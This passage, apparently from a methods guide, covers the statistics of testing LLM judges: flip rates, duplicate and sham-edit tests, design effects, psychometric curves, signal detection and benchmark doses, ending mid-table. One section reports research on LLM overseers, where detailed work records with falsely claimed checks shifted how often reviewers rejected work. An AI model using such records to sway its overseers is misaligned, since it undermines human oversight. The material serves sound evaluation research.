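An average flip rate combines many stable items with a few unstable ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, the average was 4.9%. The verdict changed at least once on only 12.5% of comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. The share of items whose verdict ever changes grows with the number of runs, so it is comparable across judges only when each has the same number of runs.

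Lowering the temperature reduces flips more for some judges than for others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A lower temperature does little to correct a judge's harshness. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that average scores moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7. Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct harshness either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the judge's score, even if that score is wrong.

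The tester has to compare the pass rates before and after an edit. Subtracting the repeat flip rate from the flip rate after the edit, as a reader might do with the figures from MAWILE, can hide a large effect. Suppose a judge passes an unchanged text in half of its runs, so two runs disagree 50% of the time. If an edit raises the pass rate to 90%, a run before the edit and a run after it still disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), so the subtraction gives zero.

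Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, developed a test of this kind for free text:

1. Run the model *k* times on the original prompt and *k* times on the edited one.
2. Measure how similar in meaning the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers after the edit.
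3. Calculate how far these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Pool all 2*k* answers, divide them at random into two groups of *k*, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one, with one added to both counts.

If the judge gives scores, the test can use the difference between two average scores instead of the similarities. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs of each version, there are only 20 ways to divide the runs into two equal groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Four runs of each version allow 70 divisions, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03.

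Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question by adding an instruction to "act as" someone, such as a doctor or a comedian. GPT-4's answers did not shift significantly for any of four medical roles, but did for two of four other roles. They also compared edits that should change a medical recommendation with edits that should not. Phi-3 did best when the permitted false alarm rate was 1%, and Mistral 7B did best at 5%. These tests concern models in general rather than judges, and each p-value applies to one prompt, so a claim about a judge needs tests on many texts.

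### Exact duplicates and equal answers

Any preference a judge reports between two identical answers is false. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, called this response "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in the dark. In their first study, three judges each compared 120 pairs of identical answers. In 40 pairs the answers were empty, in 40 they contained only spaces or similar characters, and in 40 they contained ordinary text.

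Llama 3.1 8B reported a preference in 80 of the 120 comparisons, or 67%. All 80 involved blank answers, and it reported a tie on every ordinary duplicate. From the 67% alone, a reader would have inferred that the judge reports false preferences between real answers. Its fault in handling blank answers may never matter if the software rejects them before judging.

The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. They showed each of the 60 pairs in both orders and sorted the false preferences into three kinds. In a content preference, the judge picks the same answer both times. In a position preference, it picks the same position both times, and so a different answer. In a one-sided preference, it picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. The share of calls with a false preference is

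false preference rate = content + position + ½ × one-sided

where each term on the right is a share of pairs. The half is there because only one of the two calls in a one-sided pair contains a preference.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False preferences, ordinary duplicates | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| False preferences, equal answers | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |
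| Content preferences | 2 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Position preferences | 58 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| One-sided preferences | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 21 of 60 |

The first two judges had almost the same false preference rate for different reasons. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging would cancel nearly all of Llama's false preferences, but it would leave Qwen2.5 14B's 27 preferences for one wording over another. Some of those may be reasonable, since the answers were equal only as measured by the list of requirements.

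Exact duplicates are an easy test because a judge can see that the texts match. All three judges passed it, but two of them almost always picked a winner when equal answers were worded differently. A tester who used only duplicates would set the zero-dose rate for those two judges far too low.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't replace repeated runs. When Ayyagari reversed 80 pairs, one judge's repeat flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both orders. But the two models differed clearly in quality, so the test could have missed a position preference that appears only when answers are close in quality.

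### Passing the duplicate test without being useful

A judge that always declares a tie would also pass the duplicate test, so Usami and colleagues added a test with five nested requirements for each of ten tasks. When the better answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama chose it 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 14B 100% and Qwen2.5 32B 94%. When it met five more, all three judges always chose it. But in those pairs the better answer was also four words shorter in every task, so the difference in length could have helped the judges pick it.

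A stricter prompt removed all of Qwen2.5 32B's false preferences between equal answers. It also cut the judge's success rate from 94% to 50% when the answers differed by one requirement, because the judge declared ties instead. The prompt may have made the judge require more evidence before choosing, or made it worse at detecting the difference. Testing two prompts at a few doses isn't enough to tell which happened.

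The main study used 102 new items from RewardBench 2, a public set of labelled answers, with 17 from each of six categories. The judge compared each preferred answer with an exact copy, and separately with a rejected answer of similar length. The researchers decided in advance to require evidence that the judge preferred one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time. They also measured usefulness, the share of comparisons with a rejected answer in which the judge chose the preferred one. Its lower 95% bound had to be at least 75%, a threshold also set in advance.

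| Judge | Prompt | False preferences | Usefulness | Lower bound | Useful enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | No |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | No |

Neither judge preferred a duplicate under either prompt, but both fell short on usefulness under the strict one. This is partly because the strict prompt allowed a choice only for a "material quality advantage", while the usefulness measure counted every tie as a failure. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 32B's ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 calls, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. That judge might be preferable for an application that can send ties to a person. Qwen3.6 35B benefited less from the strict prompt, since both its ties and its wrong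 choices increased, though it missed the usefulness bar by only half a percentage point.

By contrast, gpt-oss-120b was useful enough on the same items with a neutral prompt, but it preferred a duplicate twice. Although its observed rate was only 2%, the upper 95% bound was 6%, so the true rate could still have been 5% or higher.

In a further study of 485 items, Qwen3.5 35B met both conditions overall under both prompts. But on items about following precise instructions, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 calls (38%) under the strict prompt. A tester whose judge will mainly check such instructions should not rely on the overall result.

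The researchers also withheld results for a judge that violated the required format by putting code formatting around 211 of its 612 verdicts. Unreadable verdicts need to be counted separately at every dose, because if damaged texts produce more of them, dropping them can change the shape of the curve.

### Sham edits

A sham edit goes through the same rewriting process as a real one but leaves the tested feature unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether length or hedging explained why two Gemma judges scored some texts differently. Both judges scored 24 texts with unusual gaps between their scores. They scored each text unchanged, shortened, and with hedges and emphasis removed, three times per version.

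Rescoring the unchanged texts matters because the researchers had picked extreme cases. Part of an extreme gap is usually due to chance, so the gap tends to shrink on the next run with or without an edit. Without the new scores, a tester could mistake that shrinkage for an effect of the edit. In this study, the gaps on the unchanged texts closely matched the original ones (a correlation of 0.93), and neither edit changed the gaps much. Shortening changed the gap by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21.

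That interval rules out a large effect but not a small one. "No significant difference" is weak evidence of stability, because a very small test would give the same result. To show that an edit doesn't matter, the whole interval must lie within the tolerance ε. The shortening result would pass with a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations but would be inconclusive with a tolerance of 0.1.

On a ladder of doses, the sham at each level should go through as many rewrites as the real edit. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which builds its ladder in the same way as Gharsallah and colleagues, starts every dose from the same paraphrase, then passes it through the editing model once for the first level and four times for the fourth. Any damage from rewriting would therefore increase with the number of errors. A matched sham ladder would put the clean answer through one to four rounds that replace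 the marked terms with correct synonyms. The tester would then subtract the sham curve from the real one.

People need to check sham edits too, because in the study by Chen and colleagues the padding added claims. For computer code, a program can check them. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small tasks, each with two different programs that gave the same output on every permitted input. Three judges under two prompts declared a tie on every task, whichever program came first. But the tasks came from only eight simple templates, so this result is only weak evidence about how they judge prose.

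### Why the item is the unit of analysis

Suppose a tester has 200 summaries with one error each and runs the judge ten times on each. That gives 2,000 verdicts, but they are not independent, because a judge that misses an error once will probably miss it again.

The *within-item correlation* r measures the repetition. It is the share of the variation that lies between items rather than between runs of the same item. At r = 0 every run is new evidence, and at r = 1 all runs after the first are redundant. With *m* runs per item, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent calls by a factor called the *design effect*:

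design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)r

Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent calls. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. For 200 items, ten runs per item and a correlation of r = 0.8 between runs on the same item, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 2,000 calls are equivalent to 2,000 / 8.2, or about 244, independent calls.

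| Runs per item | Total calls | Equivalent independent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 222 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 238 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 244 |
| Unlimited | – | 250 |

With a design effect of 8.2, running each of 200 items ten times gives only 22% more information than running each once, while adding another 200 items, run once each, would double it. A tester who treated the 2,000 calls from the repeated runs as independent would report a standard error too small by a factor of about 2.9, the square root of the design effect.

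A correlation of 0.8 between repeated runs is realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On the benchmark's standard items, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten runs gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. For gpt-oss-20b with the original prompt, r was 0.804. They also fitted a common statistical model that treats runs as independent to estimate how often each judge accepted wrong answers. None of the model's 42 nominal 95% intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels.

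Ayyagari's results also support using more items. Gemini ranked ten models on Arena-Hard, and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. Removing the judge's run-to-run variation from the calculation still left six pairs too close to separate, because the main uncertainty came from the choice of prompts.

The five versions of one summary form a group, as do several answers to the same question. A test with 180 answers to 13 questions has 13 groups, so the tester should treat the question as the unit.

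### What zero failures can show

A judge that reports no false preference in *n* items may still have a false preference rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The study by Usami and colleagues found zero failures with *n* = 102, which is compatible with a false preference rate of up to 2.9%. With 485 items, this upper bound falls to 0.6%. A tester needs 59 items without a failure for a bound of 5%, and 299 for a bound of 1%. For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound.

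Here *n* counts items. The 40 empty duplicates in the first study all used one prompt, so *n* = 1. If a judge had passed all 40, the bound would be 95%. Entering *n* = 40 would wrongly give a bound of 7%.

The formula also assumes that the test items resemble those the judge will be used on, so a clean result on short answers does not guarantee one on long reports.

### Paired scores and sample size

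A tester can use each text as its own control by subtracting the clean version's score from the damaged version's. This *paired analysis* removes the effect of quality differences between texts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the mean difference as *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences. Suppose clean and damaged scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.8. With 100 texts, the paired standard error is 0.063. If the clean and damaged versions came from two separate sets of 100 texts, it would be 0.141, and the tester would need 500 texts in each set to match the paired result.

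The same quantities determine the required sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. For large samples, this effect is about 2.8 × *s*/√*n*. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the tester wants to detect a drop of 0.2, the test needs about (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.2)², or 125 items. Detecting a drop of 0.1 takes about four times as many items.

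Repeated runs can replace some of those items. Suppose half of the variance in the differences comes from run-to-run noise. Five runs of each version would then reduce the number of items needed from 125 to about 75, but triple the number of calls. This may be worthwhile when people have to check every edit and calls are cheap. More runs can't reduce the number of items below about 63, because the other half of the variance comes from the items.

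For whole curves or other results without a simple formula, the tester can use a *cluster bootstrap*. A computer randomly draws as many items as the original test had, with replacement, keeps all versions and runs of each drawn item together, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in the same way because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

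The bootstrap should reproduce how people will use the judge. Ayyagari first averaged all ten runs for each prompt, which understated the noise in a leaderboard that runs its judge once. Ayyagari later drew a single run instead. The bootstrap fails when a judge makes no errors in the sample. In the code study, gpt-oss-120b chose the correct program over a faulty one in all 96 tasks, so the bootstrap interval ran from 100% to 100%. The zero-failure formula gives a more sensible result, an error rate of up to 3.1%.

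### Many features at once

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of features tested, as it did with the ten cases of a SANE family. If a judge ignores 20 features and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.0025. *Holm's method*, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

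The duplicate study shows how correcting for more comparisons makes each test harder to pass. If a judge's actual rate of false preferences were 5%, the probability of it showing none across all 102 duplicates would be 0.95¹⁰², or 0.0053. Usami and colleagues tested four combinations of judge and prompt, so Holm's method multiplied this by four, to 0.021, and all four passed. With ten combinations, the same perfect results would have given 0.053, and none would have passed.

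A correction therefore requires more data. Under the formula from Rauba and colleagues, each of ten tests with a Bonferroni correction needs about 70% more runs per version than a single test to have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. A tester who is only screening for features to study later could use the *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. With either method, the number of tests counted must include every feature tried, not only those that looked interesting.

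### Fixing the plan and choosing doses

Before the first call, the tester should set the items, doses, number of runs, tolerances, exclusions and tests, as well as the expected relations. Even a small gap in this plan can make a result ambiguous. *LLM Judges as Raters* predicted that judges would be more accurate than trained human raters, but the plan did not specify on how many of the four essay sets. The best judge was more accurate on one. The researchers reported both readings of the prediction and counted it as failed under the stricter one.

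A tester can change the plan if they record why. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the budget for the editing model ran out partway through. To avoid mixing edits from two models, the researchers redid all the edits with a different model before giving any texts to the judges.

Adaptive dosing chooses each dose based on earlier responses instead of following a fixed plan. In a psychophysical *staircase*, the experimenter lowers the dose after each detection and raises it after each miss, so most trials fall near the dose that the listener detects half the time. This saves effort when each trial takes a person's time, but it suits AI judges less well because their calls can run in parallel. Most of the work is often in preparing and checking the edits, which the tester has to do before knowing whether the staircase will use them.

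A staircase run on one summary finds the threshold for that summary, which may be unusually easy or hard. It runs few trials at dose zero or at very high doses, so it estimates the zero-dose and lapse rates poorly. Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing also raises the false alarm rate. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the rate rises to about 14%.

A small pilot at widely spaced doses avoids most of these problems, as long as the tester then fixes the doses and tests them on new items. Reusing the pilot items would exaggerate the effect, because the tester chose the doses partly for a steep rise in the pilot results that may have been due to chance.

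### What reliability statistics can hide

Classical test theory offers several reliability statistics that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers and from only one run per text. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of them on short science answers. Zhu built each answer so that the correct verdict was known for all ten points on its checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 answers successfully and got 4.7% of the points wrong.

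The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so 0.52 is not evidence of a mediocre judge. KR-20 divides the variation among answers, points and a remainder. With one judge and one prompt, there is no separate share for the judge, so its errors are included in the other three.

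Of the other two statistics, the dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and the Livingston–Lewis estimate indicates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of checklist points. Neither measures the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, though both are easy to mistake for it. Zhu calculated both for the judge and for a scorer that makes no errors.

| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability: judge / error-free | Livingston–Lewis: judge / error-free |
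|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.961 | 0.741 / 0.676 | 0.882 / 0.846 |
| 5 points | 0.928 | 0.600 / 0.543 | 0.812 / 0.781 |
| 6 points | 0.900 | 0.516 / 0.541 | 0.759 / 0.750 |
| 7 points | 0.917 | 0.608 / 0.673 | 0.750 / 0.769 |

Neither statistic exceeds 0.85 for an error-free scorer, even though its accuracy is 1. At two pass marks, both statistics are lower for that scorer than for the judge.

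The choice of texts can affect a reliability coefficient more than the judge does. In simulations with the same 4.7% error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. A tester could therefore raise the coefficient by adding summaries with eight errors to a set whose summaries had only zero or one. Zhu objects to the 70% reliability floor in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* because that figure also depends on how widely the texts vary.

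The judge, Haiku, marked 10.4% of missing points as present and 0.1% of present points as missing, so it would pass more answers than it should. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. These figures exclude 30 answers for which the judge's output was unreadable. If every verdict on those answers counted as wrong, the error rate would be 18.3%.

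Zhu recommends calculating any reliability coefficient for the correct verdicts as well as for the judge's. This takes little extra work on a dose ladder, because the tester already knows which faults each version contains. Repeated runs of one prompt measure only random variation, so the tester has to vary the wording of the judge's prompt to find out whether verdicts depend on it.

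## Fitting the curve and locating the breakdown

A dose ladder gives one result for each dose. By fitting a curve through the results, a tester can estimate what happens between the tested doses and describe the judge with a few numbers. Suppose an imaginary pass-or-fail judge, Judge D, reads 200 news summaries at each of five doses and flags those it considers unfaithful to the article:

| Errors inserted | Summaries flagged | Share |
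|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 1 | 46 of 200 | 23% |
| 2 | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| 4 | 154 of 200 | 77% |
| 8 | 179 of 200 | 89.5% |

Judge D works well on badly damaged summaries and poorly on slightly damaged ones, and its performance changes gradually between the two. The point where it breaks down therefore depends on how the tester defines a breakdown.

### The psychometric function

Psychologists describe data like these with the *psychometric function*:

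P(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) F(*x*)

Here *x* is the dose, P(*x*) is the share of summaries flagged, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, explain how to fit it to the responses of human observers. For a judge, *g* is the zero-dose rate (clean summaries flagged) and *l* is the lapse rate (faulty summaries missed at any dose). Two further quantities fix the position and steepness of F:

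- The threshold *t* is the dose at which F reaches one half. A judge with a low threshold notices small faults.
- The slope *s* sets how quickly detection improves around the threshold. With a steep slope, the judge misses most faults just below the threshold and catches most just above it. With a shallow slope, it is unreliable over a wide range of doses.

Judge D has *g* = *l* = 0.05, *t* = 2 and *s* = 2, with

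F(*x*) = 1 / (1 + (*x*/2)⁻²)

At four errors, F is 0.8, so the judge flags 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 77% of summaries, or 154 of 200. It flags half of the summaries at two errors and 75% at about 3.7.

Judge E has the same zero-dose rate, threshold and slope, but a lapse rate of 0.25. It flags 10, 38, 80, 122 and 142 summaries at the five doses. Its detection rate levels off just below 75%, however many errors a summary contains. Perhaps the software cuts off the end of long articles, or a quarter of the ladders contain only a type of error that the judge misses. A developer who looked only at the threshold would think the two judges were equally good.

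A judge that has to pick the better of two versions will be right half the time if it guesses, so *g* is 0.5. Testers then often define the threshold as 75% correct, midway between guessing and a perfect score. *Learning to Observe* (Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, 2019) used that level in a test where 120 people compared original photographs with copies in which one object was lighter or darker.

The slope means something slightly different for a judge than for a person. People shown the same faint image twice may answer differently, but a model without random sampling usually gives the same answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, therefore made many images at each difficulty level, varying details such as the positions of the shapes. Judge D's 50% at two errors probably means that it nearly always flags about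 half of the summaries and nearly always misses the rest. The slope can then be shallow because some summaries are much harder than others, even if the judge has a sharp limit on each one.

### Why the lapse rate has to vary

To fit the curve, a computer searches for the values that make the observed counts most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. Many experimenters used to simplify the search by fixing the lapse rate at zero, but Wichmann and Hill show that this can badly distort the fit. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of about 50 trials and makes no mistakes in the easiest block until the last trial, when he blinks and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, that one mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The curve has to rise to 100%, which makes a miss on an easy trial almost impossible unless the whole curve is flattened. When the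 lapse rate can vary, the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

In simulations, fixing the lapse rate at zero led to slope estimates that were up to 30% too low. Collecting more trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the error, so with 960 trials the 95% interval often excluded the true value.

Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary only between 0 and 6%, because trained observers seldom lapse more often than that. That limit would be too low for many judges, including Judge E. Wichmann and Hill also warn that the fitted lapse rate is a poor estimate of the true rate. This matters little in psychology, where lapses are a nuisance, but it matters more for a judge, because its lapses are faults that users will encounter.

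Judge D was tested on 1,000 summaries, but with all four quantities free to vary, an approximate 95% interval for its lapse rate still runs from 0 to 14%. F is only 0.94 at eight errors, so the curve hasn't levelled off, and the tester needs a higher dose to find out whether the remaining misses are lapses.

### Confidence intervals for a threshold

The companion paper, Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function II*, recommends estimating the uncertainty in a threshold by simulation. The analyst assumes the fitted curve is correct, generates a few thousand artificial sets of results from it, and fits a new curve to each set. The spread of the resulting thresholds gives the uncertainty interval.

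For Judge D, a simpler large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.4 errors for the threshold and 3.2 to 4.4 for the 75% point. Both the approximation and the simulation treat all 1,000 verdicts as independent. If the same 200 articles appear at every dose, the tester should use the cluster bootstrap instead.

The choice of doses affects the intervals as much as the number of trials does. Wichmann and Hill compared seven ways of placing six doses. To estimate the slope equally precisely, the worst placements needed nearly 960 trials and the best about 300. The two worst had no dose at which the observer was expected to be right at least 95% of the time. Moving one dose in such a set from the 75% level to the 95% level improved all 12 estimates they compared, including those of the threshold. A tester who wants a precise threshold should not put every dose close to it,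 because the top of the curve helps to locate the middle.

The exact formula for F matters little near the middle of the curve. Wichmann and Hill fitted four common S-shapes that looked almost identical, and the intervals for the midpoint were nearly the same. But in one case, the interval for the dose at which F reaches 0.2 was almost twice as wide with one formula as with another. A tester who needs a point near the bottom of the curve, such as the smallest error with any effect, should try several formulas and report the range.

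### Sensitivity and the decision cutoff

A judge can lower its threshold by flagging more of everything, without getting better at finding faults. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to detect faults from its readiness to flag them. It assumes that each summary gives the judge some amount of evidence of a fault, that faulty summaries tend to give more than clean ones, and that the judge flags a summary when the evidence exceeds a *decision cutoff*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average evidence from faulty and clean summaries, measured in standard deviations.

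The tester can calculate both from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate FA is the zero-dose rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.05) = −1.64.

sensitivity = z(H) − z(FA)

cutoff = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher cutoff means the judge needs more evidence. Judge D's sensitivity is 0.91 for one error, 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 for two, 2.38 for four and 2.90 for eight.

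Suppose a developer tells Judge D to flag anything doubtful, and its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. If its sensitivity stays the same, it will flag 53% of summaries with one error and 79% of those with two. The dose at which it flags half of the summaries has fallen from two errors to about one, but the judge is no better at telling faulty summaries from clean ones. To compare judges fairly, a tester can first adjust them to the same false alarm rate, or compare the doses at which they reach the same sensitivity.

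Changing only *g* in the psychometric function doesn't reproduce this effect. With *g* at 0.20 and F unchanged, Judge D would flag 58% of summaries with two errors rather than 79%. The formula treats false alarms as random flags added to a fixed ability, while signal detection theory attributes them to a low cutoff that also raises the hit rate. After changing a prompt, the tester should run the ladder again and fit a new curve.

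### Longer work records make some reviewers more suspicious

*Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this theory to study models that review other models' work. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet every criterion in a request, such as a low price and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct version and one that failed a single criterion, and the model always saw a customer review that revealed the problem.

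The researchers varied only the work record, an account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. It was absent, short or detailed, or it was detailed and also claimed a second check of one criterion. In the faulty versions, that criterion was the one the recommendation broke, so the claim was false. These are the combined results when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurants they described:

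| Work record | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | Sensitivity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claimed second check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

An impressive record made reviewers reject more correct work. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could look like a loss of ability if accuracy were the only measure. The effect varied greatly between models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.

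In about 60% of the false alarms, the reviewer explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that explanation and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest record from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, the rate rose from 25% without a record to 65% with the longest one. Gemma 3 27B and MiniMax M2.5 showed the same pattern, while the two Claude models stayed nearly flat.

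The shift in the cutoff is well supported, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. The reviewers caught every fault at the two most detailed levels, and because z(1) is infinite, the researchers used a standard correction that replaces 100% with a slightly lower figure based on the number of trials. Twice as many perfect trials would have raised the estimated sensitivity from about 2.7 to 2.9 without any change in behaviour. The study shows that long records didn't hide obvious faults. A ladder with subtler faults, which the reviewers sometimes missed even without a record, could show whether records make faults harder to find.

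### Is the cutoff a separate setting?

Evidence from a different task suggests that developers can move a model's cutoff with little effect on its sensitivity. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule scored the evidence in each of 1,880 questions from −3 to +3, depending on how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. The right answer was "yes" for any score above zero.

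The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's share of "yes" answers. They used the curve's slope as the measure of sensitivity and the score where it crossed 50% as the cutoff. Of the 21 models with a well-determined cutoff, 18 said "yes" less often than they should have. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had cutoffs of +2.18 and −1.10, so size didn't determine the cutoff. The researchers also trained four models on outputs from copies whose internal activations they had altered, which shifted the cutoffs without a significant change in sensitivity.

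Some apparent caution may be a preference for a particular word. The researchers also reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant "go ahead". For four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution came almost entirely from a preference for answering "no". A tester can check a judge the same way by asking on some runs whether a summary contains an error and on others whether it is free of errors.

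Changing the sampling temperature doesn't isolate the cutoff. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) predicted that temperature would move only the cutoff, but both quantities changed in 168,000 trials of three models answering factual questions. One reason is that a higher temperature can change the answer as well as the model's confidence in it. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could be affected in the same way.

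Cacioli also found that the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones, whereas the simple formula for sensitivity assumes equal spread. If the evidence from faulty summaries is more spread out than the evidence from clean ones, changing the cutoff can change the calculated sensitivity even when the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose the standard deviation for clean summaries is 0.6 times that for faulty ones, a ratio within the range Cacioli found. If Judge D lowered its cutoff until it flagged 20% of clean summaries, it would flag about 69% of summaries with two errors. Its calculated sensitivity would fall from 1.64 to 1.32, although only the cutoff had moved.

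To check for unequal spread, the tester needs hit and false alarm rates at several cutoffs. A single run of a judge that gives scores from 1 to 5 provides four cutoffs, because the tester can count a summary as flagged if it scores below 5, 4, 3 or 2. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) for these cutoffs should give a line with a slope of about 1.

### The highest dose without a visible effect

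Toxicologists face a similar choice when they look for a safe dose of a chemical. They have traditionally used the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, the highest tested dose at which a study finds no evidence of harm. The equivalent for a judge would be the largest number of errors that doesn't significantly raise its flagging rate.

The no-observed-effect level depends on the size of the study. With 200 summaries per dose, Judge D flags 46 with one error and 10 with none, a difference that chance would almost never produce. With 20 per dose, the same rates give about five against one, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.18. At two errors, the smaller study has 10 against one, with a p-value of 0.003. For the same judge, the smaller study would therefore put the no-observed-effect level at one error, while the larger study would show an effect at every dose above zero.

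In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason to prefer another method. They note that when the outcome is whether an animal is affected, the undetected effect at such a level can exceed 10%, and they suggest calculating how large it could be. For Judge D with 20 summaries per dose, the data are consistent with an increase in flagging of up to about 40 percentage points at one error.

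A small sample makes a judge look less responsive to errors than it is, which is a cautious mistake. In an invariance test, however, a small sample makes the judge look more stable than it is.

### Benchmark doses

In the newer method, the analyst chooses the size of effect that matters, the *benchmark response*, and uses the fitted curve to estimate the dose that produces it, the *benchmark dose*. This dose can lie between two tested doses, and the estimate uses all the data rather than comparing each dose separately with zero. Having less data widens the interval but doesn't systematically raise or lower the estimate. With 20 summaries per dose instead of 200, the interval for Judge D's threshold would widen from 1.7–2.4 errors to roughly 1.1–3.5.

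For yes-or-no outcomes, the EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, recommends always reporting the dose for 10% *extra risk*:

extra risk = (P(*x*) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Extra risk is the share of otherwise unaffected cases in which the dose produces an effect. For a judge, it is the share of summaries that the judge flags because of the errors, out of all those it would have passed without them. The EPA chose 10% extra risk for comparisons because it is close to the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect. For other purposes, the agency recommends choosing the level case by case.

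The table compares several definitions for the two imaginary judges:

| Definition of the breakdown point | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|
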